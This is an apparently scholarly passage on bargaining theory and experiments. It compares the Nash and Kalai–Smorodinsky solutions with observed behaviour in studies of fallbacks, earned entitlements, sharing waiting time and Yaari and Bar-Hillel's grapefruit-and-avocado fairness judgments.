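Players who knew only how the other ranked the bundles, not what they were worth, wasted much less. In a similar problem, only two of 24 pairs kept the division that was equal in rank but worse for both. Herreiner and Puppe suspect that unequal ranks are easier to accept because they don't necessarily mean unequal money. Beliefs about the other player may matter too. In *Testing (Beliefs about) Social Preferences*, Chmura, Kube and colleagues had pairs try to coordinate on either an equal outcome or an unequal one that was better for both. Pairs coordinated on the unequal outcome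 less often as the gap grew, and players' beliefs about their opponents explained the results better than a preference for equality did.

### The price of equality

People's willingness to give up a larger total for equality differs between experiments. When the only alternative was 40 and 120, 32% of pairs chose 50 each in the 2018 study and 69% did in the later one, although the exchange rate was the same. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that differences in the participants, or in the other contracts they saw during the session, may be the cause.

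Most pairs in both studies kept equality when the favoured player would have gained up to about three points for each point the other gave up. At almost five points, buyers who were short of money and their sellers still kept their gains nearly equal. At seven points, the two studies' results differ. All these trade-offs involved small sums. The player who accepted 40 points instead of 50 gave up 50 pence, and only if that round counted.

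People are much less willing to accept a larger total that puts one of them below their fallback. In *The Efficiency of Direct Public Involvement in Environmental Policymaking*, Bruce and Clark had pairs in New Zealand negotiate face to face over two goods, with fallbacks worth $13.15 and $6.85. One allocation gave each player $18.10. Another raised the total from $36.20 to $47.37 but gave the player with the better fallback less than $13.15. With full information, 69% of pairings chose the equal allocation, which was also the Nash solution. Almost none made either player worse off than the fallback, whereas some of the hen farmers had accepted less than their fallback to get equal earnings.

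## How much does a better fallback position buy?

The pairs in New Zealand treated fallbacks only as a floor, but Nash's theory predicts that a better fallback raises a bargainer's share even when the fallback is far too small to tempt anybody to walk away. In experiments that vary the fallbacks, the share usually does rise, but by less than predicted.

### Fifty cents for every dollar

Suppose A and B divide a fixed sum $S$, their fallbacks are $d_A$ and $d_B$, and A gets $x$. The Nash solution maximises

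$$(x - d_A)(S - x - d_B).$$

Moving a dollar from B to A raises A's gain and lowers B's by the same amount, so the product grows as long as B's gain is the larger one. It is largest when the two gains are equal, which means

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(S + d_A - d_B).$$

An extra dollar in A's fallback therefore raises A's payoff by fifty cents, and an extra dollar in B's fallback lowers it by fifty cents. The sizes of these effects add up to one, so if A's fallback rises by a dollar while B's falls by a dollar, A should get a dollar more.

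The combined effect of the two fallbacks on a player's payoff is a more robust test than either effect alone. Suppose A is the tougher negotiator and takes 70% of the gains from agreement. An extra dollar of fallback for A then raises A's payoff by 30 cents, and an extra dollar for B lowers it by 70 cents, so the sizes of the two effects still add up to one dollar. Risk aversion doesn't lower the combined effect either. Anbarci and Feltovich report that the Nash solution implies a combined effect of exactly one under one of the two usual models of risk aversion, and at least one under the other.

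The equalising rules imply something else:

| Rule | Both fallbacks below half the sum | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, equal gain | 1 | 1 |
| Equal division | 0 | 0 |
| Deal-me-out | 0 | 1 |

(The combined effect, for risk-neutral bargainers.)

Deal-me-out can also give A a full dollar for each extra dollar of fallback, but for a different reason. Once A's fallback exceeds half the sum, A receives exactly that fallback, and B's fallback makes no difference.

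### Equal splits that cost money

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer reported some of the earliest evidence in 1982. As Anbarci and Feltovich describe the experiment, pairs bargained over a fixed sum, and a random draw decided which player had the better fallback. The stronger player's fallback was worth between 79% and 85% of the sum, and the weaker player's at most 8%. With fallbacks of 81 and 8 out of 100, the Nash solution gives the stronger player 86.5.

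Many pairs split the money equally, which left the stronger player with about 40% less than they could have had without a deal. Some hen farmers gave up a similar share, 44%, for equality, but none gave up 62%.

Hoffman and Spitzer's participants bargained face to face and had to sign a record sheet together if they reached a deal. Insisting on 86.5% is harder in front of the person who would get the rest, particularly when a random draw is the only justification. Anbarci and Feltovich suspect that this lack of anonymity explains part of the result. It may also explain why, in a 1985 follow-up, stronger players who had won their position in a game of skill still averaged less than their fallback.

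### When is a threat to leave worth anything?

The Nash formula treats every fallback alike, but it can matter whether a bargainer receives it during the talks or only by leaving them. A worker negotiating a wage might have both strike pay and a job offer from another firm. Strike pay reduces what the worker loses from each day of delay, so the worker can hold out longer and the employer has to offer more. The job offer is worth something only if the worker leaves. If the employer already offers a better wage, it knows the worker will stay and has no reason to offer more.

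Economists call the job offer an outside option. If the Nash formula treats it as a fallback, each side gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left, which is known as "splitting the difference." The deal-me-out rule ignores an outside option worth less than an equal share.

Deal-me-out was the more accurate of the two predictions in Binmore and colleagues' 1989 experiment, so an outside option seemed to matter only if the bargainer would otherwise have used it.

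Many laboratory fallbacks are somewhere between strike pay and a job offer. The hen farmers received theirs if they quit or if time ran out. Even a small fallback can help if it is paid when time runs out, because talks sometimes fail when nobody wants them to. If a 50/50 deal falls through, a player with a fallback of 30 loses 20 and one with nothing loses 50, so the first player risks less by holding out for more.

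### Under-response in two kinds of game

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, drew new fallbacks at random in every round, each worth between 5% and 45% of the total, so an equal split always gave each player more than their fallback. Players responded about half as much as the theory predicts, both to their own fallback and to the other player's. This shortfall persisted with practice and under moderate changes in the stakes.

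The combined effect differed between the two games, at about 0.4 in the Nash demand game and about 0.6 in unstructured bargaining. Other researchers have found similar shortfalls. In a 1993 experiment by Kahn and Murnighan, which varied several sources of bargaining power, the response was 48% to 88% of the predicted size, depending on how they measured it.

The later experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich added cases in which one side's fallback was more than half the total. The 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen bargained in pairs over how to split £10. Before each negotiation, they spent five minutes turning letters into numbers using a key, and each correct "word" added 15 pence to their fallback. The computer gave one member of each pair shorter words, which participants were not told. Fallbacks averaged about £4.30 for the players with shorter words and about £2.60 for their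 partners, and in 24% of pairs one fallback was above £5.

Half the participants played the Nash demand game. The others had two minutes to exchange proposals, without any messages, and could accept any proposal the other had made. These are the results for pairs who agreed:

| Game | One fallback above £5? | Combined effect | 95% confidence interval | Exactly equal agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
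| Demand game | no | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.46 | 54% |
| Free bargaining | no | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.88 | 42% |
| Demand game | yes | 0.72 | 0.55 to 0.89 | 5% |
| Free bargaining | yes | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.02 | 8% |

If your fallback rose by £1 and your partner's fell by £1, you would get 25 pence more in the first row and 87 pence more in the last. The theory predicts a gain of £1 in every row, but only the last row's interval includes £1.

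Anbarci and Feltovich give two reasons why bargainers stay near 50/50. First, players in the demand game have to guess what the other will ask for, and £5 is the safe demand. Free bargaining removes much of this guesswork, and 80% of pairs agreed, compared with 62% in the demand game. Second, when both fallbacks are below £5, an equal split leaves both players better off than no deal, so it is still easy to settle on. An equal split leaves someone worse off than no deal only when one fallback is above £5. Only the last row combines free bargaining with a fallback above £5, so neither reason applies there.

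The 0.68 in the second row may be an average over two kinds of pairs. If the 42% who split equally ignored the fallbacks and everybody else followed the theory exactly, the combined effect would be roughly 0.58, well within the confidence interval. The same rough calculation for the demand game gives 0.46, almost twice the actual effect. Many of the players there who didn't settle on exactly half must therefore have paid little attention to the fallbacks too.

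The last row is weaker support for Nash than it looks. It rests on about 40 agreements, and the difference between 0.87 and the 0.72 in the demand game is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11). Deal-me-out also implies a combined effect of one when a fallback exceeds half the total. With fallbacks of £6 and £2, for example, equal gain gives £7 and £3, while deal-me-out gives £6 and £4. If the fallbacks change to £7 and £1, both rules give the favoured player £1 more, so the combined effect doesn't show which rule people were following.

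The second row does separate them, and deal-me-out fails there because it predicts no response at all. This conflicts with the 1989 result, possibly because a fifth of the Aberdeen pairs in free bargaining failed to agree, so players had reason to worry about ending up with their fallbacks even when leaving made no sense.

### Sharing a wait

Fallbacks mattered even less when people had to divide something unpleasant. Kroll, Morgenstern and colleagues (2012), in *Bargaining power does not matter when sharing losses*, had 42 pairs of students in Magdeburg divide 100 tokens. Each token a player took added to their waiting time in a soundproof cabin with no phone, book or music. Anyone who left early had to return the 10-euro fee, but nobody left early.

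In the basic version, each token meant a minute of waiting for player 1 and only 12 seconds for player 2. If they failed to agree, player 1 would wait 200 minutes and player 2 would wait 60. Player 2 had by far the better fallback, but the Nash solution also takes account of player 2's shorter wait per token, and gives player 2 all 100 tokens. The rule of equal gains over the fallbacks would be the harshest for player 1, who would take all 100 tokens and wait 100 minutes, while player 2 would not wait at all.

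The other versions halved the cost of player 2's tokens, added a fixed wait of 30 minutes for player 1 and 5 minutes for player 2 that no deal could remove, or did both. The table shows how many tokens player 1 took.

| Version | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gain | Equal total waits | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 40 | 100 | 17 | 23 |
| Fixed waits added | 0 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 19 |
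| Player 2's tokens cheaper | 0 | 40 | 100 | 9 | 13 |
| Cheaper tokens and fixed waits | 0 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 2 |

(With fixed waits, player 1 waits longer than player 2 even without taking any tokens, so 0 is the closest the pair can get to equality.)

Equal total waits came closest overall. The 19 in the second row is high because one player who had agreed in the chat to take ten tokens then entered 100, which alone raised the average of the ten pairs by nine. Equality also lengthened the total wait. In the basic version it made each player wait about 17 minutes, 33 in total, whereas the total would have been 20 if player 2 had taken every token.

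The fixed waits add the same amount to a player's wait under every deal and under no deal, so they don't change the deal that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or equal-gain solution predicts. But the participants did take them into account. With the cheaper tokens, player 1's average fell from 13 tokens to 2 when player 1 had to wait an extra half hour regardless of the outcome.

The experiment does not fully support the claim in the title that bargaining power does not matter. Player 2's fallback was a 60-minute wait, far worse than 17 minutes, so player 2 never had a reason to walk out. Deal-me-out also prescribes equal waits in that situation. The experiment shows that people ignore a better fallback when nobody would want to use it, at least when sharing a wait. It did not test what they would do if player 2 could have left after ten minutes.

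### Rejecting fallbacks, or settling on what is easy?

When neither fallback in Aberdeen was above £5, fallbacks counted for more than twice as much in free bargaining as in the demand game. If people thought that a better fallback gave no claim to a larger share, they should think so under both procedures. Anbarci and Feltovich see no plausible reason why a dislike of inequality would depend on the bargaining procedure, and conclude that it can explain only part of their results. Much of the shortfall in demand games is therefore probably due to coordination problems. Most people who bargained freely gave some weight to a better fallback.

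The jump in response once a fallback exceeds half is less decisive, because it could reflect either the loss of a focal point or a mild dislike of inequality. With fallbacks of 60 and 20 out of 100, the formula for disliking inequality makes an equal split worth 50 to the stronger player and quitting worth 60 − 40β, where β measures how much a person minds each dollar of being ahead. Anyone with a β below 0.25 would rather quit. So people who dislike inequality a little would also stop splitting equally at about the point where it begins to cost them money.

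Coordination can't explain why people accept less than they could get by leaving. Hoffman and Spitzer's pairs did this often and the hen farmers fairly often, but in Aberdeen only 8% of the free-bargaining agreements were equal when one fallback was above £5. The Aberdeen players could not talk to each other. In the other two experiments, players could talk face to face or by chat, so the weaker side could ask for equality and make it uncomfortable for the stronger side to refuse. The Aberdeen players had also earned their fallbacks, which may have made them less willing to give anything up.

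The waiting experiment also fits fairness better than coordination, since the students could chat for as long as they liked and only one pair failed to agree. But 30 of the 42 pairs mentioned equal waits before any other division, as one would expect if equal waits were a focal point. Kroll and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about the motive. The subtitle of their working paper referred to evidence for "inequality aversion", while that of the published article (Kroll, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2014) referred to an "equal split". There is some separate evidence of generosity over losses from ultimatum games. Schosser and Vogt's *When proposers demand less without need* found that proposers offered more when dividing a loss than when dividing a gain, although responders did not expect more.

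Anbarci and Feltovich conjecture that much could depend on presentation. If an experimenter paid both players their fallbacks first and had them bargain over the remainder, they suggest, most pairs would split the remainder equally, as the Nash solution prescribes. People would then be accepting fallbacks as the basis of a fair division simply because the money was already theirs. The Magdeburg experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the student pairs took Player 1's extra half hour into account when they divided the rest, even though it was settled before the bargaining began.

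## Do people think those who earned more should get more?

The bargaining formulas don't depend on who produced the money, unless the work changed someone's fallback or the possible agreements. Most people think work should count for more than that. Economists call a claim to a larger share an earned entitlement when it rests on work or performance rather than chance. How much weight people give such a claim depends a lot on whether they are judging a division or bargaining over one.

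### Winning the better position

In Hoffman and Spitzer's 1982 experiment, a random draw decided who held the stronger position. Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, asked whether the stronger players gave up so much because their position had been assigned at random. They varied whether the stronger position went to the winner of a coin toss or the winner of a game of skill, and whether the instructions told the winner that they had earned the right to it or simply assigned it. An earlier working paper of the same title describes the aim as testing how the method of allocating an entitlement affects whether people think it fair to treat it as a right.

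Stronger players kept the most when they had won the game and been told they had earned the position, but game winners still received less on average than their fallback. Telling players they have earned a right also makes the result harder to interpret, because they may come to believe it, or they may only conclude that the experimenter won't disapprove if they use it.

Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren used a dictator game, which involves no bargaining, in a 2002 study. Some dictators received their money from the experimenters, and others earned it by answering exam questions. Most dictators who were given the money passed some of it on to a stranger. Most who had earned it kept it all, and nearly all of them did so when the experimenters could not tell who had made which decision. Jakiela cites this as one of several studies in which university students treated earned and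 unearned income differently.

These dictators felt entitled to what they had earned, but we don't learn whether the strangers agreed, because they had no say. The ultimatum game gives the recipient a veto. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues reported in 1994 that proposers who had earned their role offered less than those who got it by chance. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, by Demiral and Mollerstrom (2020), describes three experiments with more than 1,250 participants that failed to replicate this effect.

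Gantner and Oexl (2023) nevertheless say the evidence is unambiguous that entitlements matter in bargaining. The difference may arise because they are writing about partners who contribute to a joint surplus. Someone who wins the right to make an offer by doing well in a quiz hasn't produced any of the money, so the other player has little reason to accept a smaller share.

### When the earned claims add up to too much

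Earned claims can also conflict. For example, a firm may have promised its staff salaries it can no longer afford, with no court or contract to settle how much each employee should lose. Gächter and Riedl's *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2003; journal version 2005) recreated this situation with 90 students in Vienna.

Each pair took the roles of two department heads who shared a salary budget of 2,490 points. The one who did better on a general knowledge quiz had a claim to 1,660 points and the other to 830. The pair then rolled two dice, which gave them a one in twelve chance of receiving exactly those amounts. Otherwise the budget shrank to 2,050 points, and they had 15 minutes to agree by computer on how to divide it. If they failed, both got nothing.

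After the budget shrank, the quiz result did not affect either player's options. Both players could reach the same divisions and would get zero if they failed to agree, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, equal-gain and equal-division rules all give each player 1,025 points. In the same laboratory, pairs who bargained over 2,050 points without a quiz or claims split them equally whenever they agreed.

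Pairs with claims gave the quiz winner 60.5% on average. Only 11% of the agreements were equal splits, and the most common one gave the winner 67%, the share proportional to the claims. Just before the bargaining, all participants privately said what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The winners' average answer was 64.0% for the winner and the losers' was 61.6%, so the losers largely accepted that they should get less. Self-interest showed more in the opening offers. Losers who made opening offers gave the winner 52.4% on average, though they thought the winner deserved 61.1%.

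Small differences of opinion about fair shares slowed agreement. Pairs whose ideas of a fair share added up to more than the total took 737 seconds on average to agree, compared with 435 seconds for the others. This fits Birkeland and Tungodden's argument that conflicting ideas of fairness can obstruct a deal, although here they mostly delayed it.

### Judging and bargaining

Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, compared judgments of fairness with the agreements bargainers reached. They described the shrunken budget to 59 students and asked what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division. Other students earned the claims in a quiz and then bargained. The claims were 1,640 and 850 points in one version and 1,980 and 510 in the other. The total to divide was again 2,050.

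Theorists have several rules for such problems. Proportional division cuts every claim by the same percentage. The equal-loss rule cuts every claim by the same number of points. The equal-award rule gives everyone the same amount, but never more than their claim. The table shows the share each rule gives to the person with the larger claim.

| | Claims 1,640 and 850 | Claims 1,980 and 510 |
|---|---|---|
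| Equal division | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Equal awards | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Proportional division | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Equal losses | 69.3% | 85.9% |
| Average judgment of what is fair | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| Average agreement | 57.3% | 58.5% |

The claims strongly affected what respondents judged fair but hardly affected what bargainers agreed to. With the more unequal claims, bargainers gave the stronger claimant 17 percentage points less than respondents considered fair. The weaker claimant got about 850 points on average, more than the 510 they would have received for their quiz result if the budget had not shrunk. Nine of the 22 agreements in this version split the points exactly equally.

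Gächter and Riedl also asked new respondents to rank the four rules. Proportional division came first for 27 of the 31 respondents given the moderate claims and 19 of the 29 given the very unequal ones. Equal division came last on average in both groups.

We can apply the two leading bargaining solutions to these numbers if we treat each claim as the most its holder may receive. Without those limits, the Nash solution would give each person 1,025 points. With claims of 1,640 and 850, the weaker claimant can have only 850, so the division is 1,200 and 850, which is the equal-award rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of their maximum, which is proportional division and yields 1,350 and 700 points. So the respondents' favourite rule was in effect Kalai–Smorodinsky, while the bargainers with moderate claims ended up close to Nash. The match with Nash is based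 on only nine agreements, and it disappears with the more unequal claims, where bargainers gave the stronger claimant far less than either solution does.

Agreements probably differ from judgments because the weaker claimant could veto any deal. Someone who expects to be offered 20% can credibly ask for more when refusal leaves both sides with nothing, and an equal split is easy to ask for. Gächter and Riedl add that negotiators differ in toughness and may shift their view of what is fair towards what benefits them.

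In the earlier experiment, where the claims were in nearly the same ratio as the moderate claims here, agreements were closer to what people called fair. Those bargainers had to state a fair division just before bargaining, which may have made them more reluctant to depart from it.

### Effort, luck and output

In these experiments a quiz decided the claims, and everyone could see who had done better. Outside the laboratory, earnings also depend on circumstances people don't control, and those who want to reward earners may disagree about whether to reward luck. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) separated effort from luck in an experiment with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school.

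Each student started with 300 kroner and decided how much to invest in each of two games. Chance determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. In each game, students were then paired with an anonymous partner, saw what both had invested and produced, and proposed how to divide the total. The computer later carried out one of the proposals without any negotiation, which made this a dictator game.

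Cappelen and colleagues consider three ideals of fairness. Suppose A invests 200 kroner that quadruple to 800, and B invests 100 kroner that double to 200. Together they have 1,000.

- A strict egalitarian divides everything equally, 500 each.
- A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, and so divides the total in proportion to the investments, about 667 and 333.
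- A libertarian gives each person what they produced, 800 and 200.

It is not easy to tell which ideal a person holds, because people also want money. Three quarters of the students offered their partner less than any of the three ideals required. Cappelen and colleagues therefore assumed that a student who keeps $y$ out of a total of $X$ and regards $m$ as their own fair share has the utility

$$\gamma y - \beta\,\frac{(y-m)^2}{2X},$$

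where $\gamma$ is the weight on money and $\beta$ the weight on fairness. The best choice is then $y = m + \gamma X/\beta$, the fair share plus an extra amount that shrinks as the person cares more about fairness. Selfishness adds the same percentage of the total in every situation, whereas the fair share moves with the investments and the rates of return. This allows a statistical model to estimate how common each ideal is, even though it can't classify individual students.

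An estimated 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% were liberal egalitarians and 18.4% were libertarians. The standard errors are about nine percentage points for the two larger groups, so we can't be sure which is larger. It seems clear that no single ideal had nearly everyone's support, even among students of the same age at the same school. More than half thought investment should count, and most of those didn't think luck should.

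Luhan and colleagues found that bargainers invoke whichever principle gives them the most. The Norwegian students did little of this. If they had always picked the most profitable ideal, they could have justified keeping an average of 59% in games where the ideals could differ and 50% in the others. But they kept 73% and 71%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Perhaps people have less need for a principle that favors them when nobody can refuse their proposal.

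Effort is also harder to separate from luck than this design suggests, because circumstances influence how hard people work. Andre (2021) finds that people don't correct for this when they judge merit, since they can't know what someone would have done in equal circumstances.

### Choosing a rule before knowing your position

Takeuchi, Veszteg and colleagues (2022) studied bargaining over a sum that the two parties had produced together. Participants earned different endowments, which became their inputs to the sum. When the sum was proportional to the inputs, proportional division prevailed. In that experiment, each participant's endowment depended on their rank among all participants and stayed the same with every partner.

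Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), in *When Norms are Abandoned*, expected the same result but didn't get it. They asked 114 students to choose a rule for dividing a joint sum before knowing whether they would be the larger or smaller contributor. The students then did a tedious task that involved moving sliders on a screen to an exact position. In each of eight rounds they met a new partner, and the one who had done better on the task received an endowment of 400, 500 or 600 yen, while the other received 100, 200 or 300. Both endowments went into a joint investment that grew to between 1,000 and 2,000 yen. If the pair failed to agree, each got their endowment back.

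Suppose the endowments are 400 and 100 and the investment grows to 2,000. Equal division gives each person 1,000. Equal gain returns each person's endowment and splits the remaining 1,500 equally, so the larger contributor gets 400 + 750 = 1,150 and the smaller one 100 + 750 = 850. Proportional division gives the larger contributor four fifths of the total, 1,600, and the smaller one 400.

Equal gain was the most popular rule among the students (40%), followed by proportional division (35%) and equal division (25%). Equal gain's lead is not statistically significant.

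When two students who had chosen the same rule met, each could accept the division it prescribed or insist on bargaining. Students accepted the division in 74% of these decisions, but 48% of the pairs still bargained because one refusal was enough to force it. The refusals closely followed self-interest. The table shows how often students abandoned the rule they shared with their partner.

| Own endowment (yen) | Equal division | Equal gain | Proportional division |
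|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 33% | 90% |
| 200 | 0% | 17% | 66% |
| 300 | 0% | 22% | 35% |
| 400 | 7% | 28% | 5% |
| 500 | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| 600 | 67% | 28% | 0% |

Nobody abandoned equal division after getting a small endowment, and nobody abandoned proportional division after getting one of the two largest. People who followed equal gain abandoned it at roughly similar rates whatever their endowment. People refused more often when they could bargain freely (35%) than when they could only state a demand without communicating (20%).

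Pham and colleagues conclude that people are more attached to equality than to proportionality, because students abandoned equal division in 15% of cases and proportional division in 33%. But the financial incentive to switch wasn't always the same. In the example, moving from proportional division to equal gain gives the smaller contributor 450 yen more, which more than doubles their payoff. Moving from equal division to equal gain gives the larger contributor only 150 yen more. This difference is smaller when the investment grows less, but it may explain part of the gap between the two rates.

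### Does this rescue Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky?

Equal gain, the most popular rule in this experiment, is also the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as it is whenever risk-neutral bargainers divide a fixed sum. It was also closer than the other two rules to 52% of the deals that pairs reached in free bargaining and 46% of the demands in the demand games.

This result looks much better than the two solutions' record on the hen farms, but the settings differed in ways that favour equal gain. The experimenters assigned the hen farmers their fallbacks, whereas the students in Pham's experiment had earned and invested theirs. Getting your stake back and sharing the profit is a familiar idea in business. The result also fits Anbarci and Feltovich's conjecture about paying out the fallbacks first, although their own participants had earned their fallbacks too and still made limited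 use of them.

The figures for agreements are weaker evidence for equal gain than they appear, because equal gain always lies between the other two rules. A pair that compromises between equal and proportional division will often end up closest to equal gain without having considered it. In the example, any deal that gives the larger contributor between 1,075 and 1,375 yen counts as closest to equal gain. Unlike the hen farmers, the students had also read an explanation of all three rules, and "rule" was the most common word in their messages apart from polite phrases.

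Even the students who deliberately chose equal gain chose to share a profit equally. They didn't endorse the features that distinguish Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky from equal gain, such as ignoring that a token is worth twice as much to one person. So the experiment doesn't affect the evidence against those two solutions from poker chips, lottery prizes and cash-poor buyers. It does weaken the impression that people accept a division based on fallbacks only if someone threatens to leave. Many also accept one if the fallback is something the person has earned and put in.

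The endowments affect the formulas' results only because each student would get theirs back without a deal. If both students had stood to get nothing without one, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would have given each of them 1,000 yen, whatever they had put in. The Viennese quiz winners and their partners would have got nothing without a deal, but the partners usually gave the winners more than half.

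## How do people with no stake in the outcome divide things?

Bargaining power probably pulled the Viennese agreements towards an equal split, but it doesn't influence outside judges. An experimenter can also change one fact about the people being judged and see whether the judges' answer changes, whereas in real bargaining the same change often alters someone's power too.

But judges give up nothing themselves when they are generous with other people's goods, and this matters especially for judgments about need. *The impact of need on distributive decisions* (Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger, 2020) points out that the evidence for giving more to those who need more rests mainly on what people say they prefer, unlike the evidence for equality and for rewarding contributions. The wording of the question can also matter, and the best-known experiment of this kind deliberately varied it.

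### Vitamins for Jones and Smith

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. Most applicants were aged 18 to 23. The question came at the end of their entrance examination, and they had five minutes to choose a division from a list or write in their own. Each applicant saw only one version of the question.

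In the first version, Jones gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both care only about getting as much of the vitamin as possible, and they can't trade afterwards.

An efficient division gives Smith all the avocados, because they do nothing for Jones. If Jones gets $g$ grapefruit, Jones's payoff is $100g$ milligrams and Smith's is $600 + 50(12-g) = 1200 - 50g$. The bargaining rules' prescriptions also depend on the fallback, which is what each person gets without an agreement. The question doesn't specify one, so a theorist has to supply it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel considered both a fallback of nothing and an equal split of the fruit, which is worth 600 milligrams to each person.

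With a fallback of nothing, the Nash solution maximises

$$100g\,(1200-50g) = 5000\,g\,(24-g),$$

which is largest at $g = 12$, so Jones gets every grapefruit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution looks at the most each could get, which is 1,200 milligrams for both, and so gives them equal amounts. That happens at $g = 8$, with 800 milligrams each, and equal gain prescribes the same. The utilitarian rule gives Jones all 12, because each grapefruit is worth twice as much to Jones.

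With the equal split as the fallback, Jones gains $100(g-6)$ and Smith gains $50(12-g)$. The product of these gains is largest at $g = 9$. Kalai–Smorodinsky also gives 9, because Jones could gain at most 600 and Smith at most 300, and at $g = 9$ each gets half of that. Equal gain still gives 8, and the utilitarian rule still gives 12.

The other two versions kept the numbers but changed what they meant. In the tastes version, Jones will pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the beliefs version, Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, Smith believes that each contains 50, and nobody knows the true amounts.

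| Jones's share | Payoffs (Jones, Smith) | Rules that prescribe it (fallback) | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | none | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 600, 900 | none of these | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 800, 800 | Kalai–Smorodinsky (nothing), equal gain (either) | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 900, 750 | Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky (equal split) | 8% | 24% | 4% |
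| 12 grapefruit | 1200, 600 | Nash (nothing), utilitarian (either) | 2% | 35% | 7% |

(Smith gets the rest. The groups had 163, 122 and 145 respondents.)

When the numbers described needs, four out of five people equalised the vitamins. When they described tastes, the most popular answer gave Jones all the grapefruit, and only 28% chose equal payoffs. If Jones and Smith had each started with six of each fruit, they could have reached the popular division by swapping Smith's six grapefruit for Jones's six avocados, and Smith would have lost nothing. People who think markets should settle matters of taste may see nothing unfair in that.

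Respondents answered the beliefs version differently. A third split both fruits equally, although Jones and Smith would both prefer nine grapefruit for Jones and everything else for Smith. Yaari and Bar-Hillel defend the equal split. By Jones's own beliefs, switching to the other division would cut Smith's vitamins from 600 to 300 milligrams, so a considerate Jones would refuse it. But it's not obvious that Jones has a duty to protect Smith from Smith's beliefs.

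A second question about beliefs removed this complication. Reuben and Simeon inherit an estate worth $1,000, but Reuben believes it is worth $1,200 and Simeon believes it is worth $800. The brothers don't speak, and neither will ever learn what the other got. Of 62 respondents, 52% ignored the beliefs and gave each brother $500. The rest gave Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each would think he had received half. Support for ignoring beliefs was up from 34% on the earlier question, but we can't attribute the whole rise to the new question, because these respondents came from audiences at lectures on distributive justice and not from the examination.

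### What if Smith gets less from each fruit?

The 82% who equalised the vitamins could have been following the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, equal gain, equal division or maximin. Maximin, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. To separate these rules, Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked new groups the same question but lowered the amount of vitamin Smith gets from each fruit.

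| Grapefruit for Jones | Smith gets 50 mg per fruit | Smith gets 20 mg | Smith gets 9.1 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, fallback of nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, fallback of nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, fallback of equal split | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Equal gain, fallback of nothing | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal gain, fallback of equal split | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Utilitarian sum | 12 | 12 | 12 |
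| Most common answer | 8 (82%) | 4 (82%) | 2 (38%) |

Smith's worse metabolism doesn't change the division under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it only multiplies Smith's payoffs by a constant. Bargainers violated this property, called scale invariance, when they could compare their money. Judges with nothing to gain violated it too, so selfish haggling can't be the whole reason. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution matched 82% of answers in the first column but only 7% in the second, where 82% gave Jones four grapefruit, so that each person got 400 milligrams.

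The judges also accepted a much lower total of vitamins for the sake of equality. Moving one grapefruit from Jones to Smith takes 100 milligrams from Jones and gives Smith 50, 20 or 9.1, so Jones loses two, five or about eleven milligrams for each one Smith gains. Support for equality held up when Jones lost five, but fell to 38% when he lost eleven. In that case, 27% gave each person six grapefruit and 12% gave Jones all of them. In the contract experiments, most pairs kept equality when one person lost up to about three points for each point the other gained, and the results were mixed at seven. The judges therefore look somewhat more egalitarian than bargainers, although vitamins may matter more to people than points do, and the judges weren't giving up anything of their own.

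### Why utilities aren't enough

The needs and tastes versions have the same possible payoffs and the same fallbacks, so a bargaining formula gives the same answer for both and can't fit both sets of judgments.

In the first table this looks like a modest problem, since a rule of equal payoffs would match the most common answer in two of the three columns and the choice of 28% of people in the third. The conflict is much sharper when Smith's number is 20. In the needs version 82% chose equal payoffs, but only 6% did in the tastes version, where 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. People compensated Smith for a poor metabolism but not for a weak liking for fruit, so no single division had much support in both versions.

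The utility numbers represent each person's preferences correctly in both versions of the problem, which is all that Nash's theory requires. A defender of the formulas could still object that these are the wrong utilities. Someone who doesn't care much for grapefruit is not worse off in the way that someone short of vitamins is, so the two versions may not be the same problem. But a theorist who adjusts the numbers until the formula gives the answer people find fair is relying on a moral judgment that isn't part of the formula.

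Another possible repair is to label each problem as one of needs or tastes and use a different formula for each type. Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubt this would work, because most real problems mix the two. They mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, which could count as a need, a taste or a matter of productivity.

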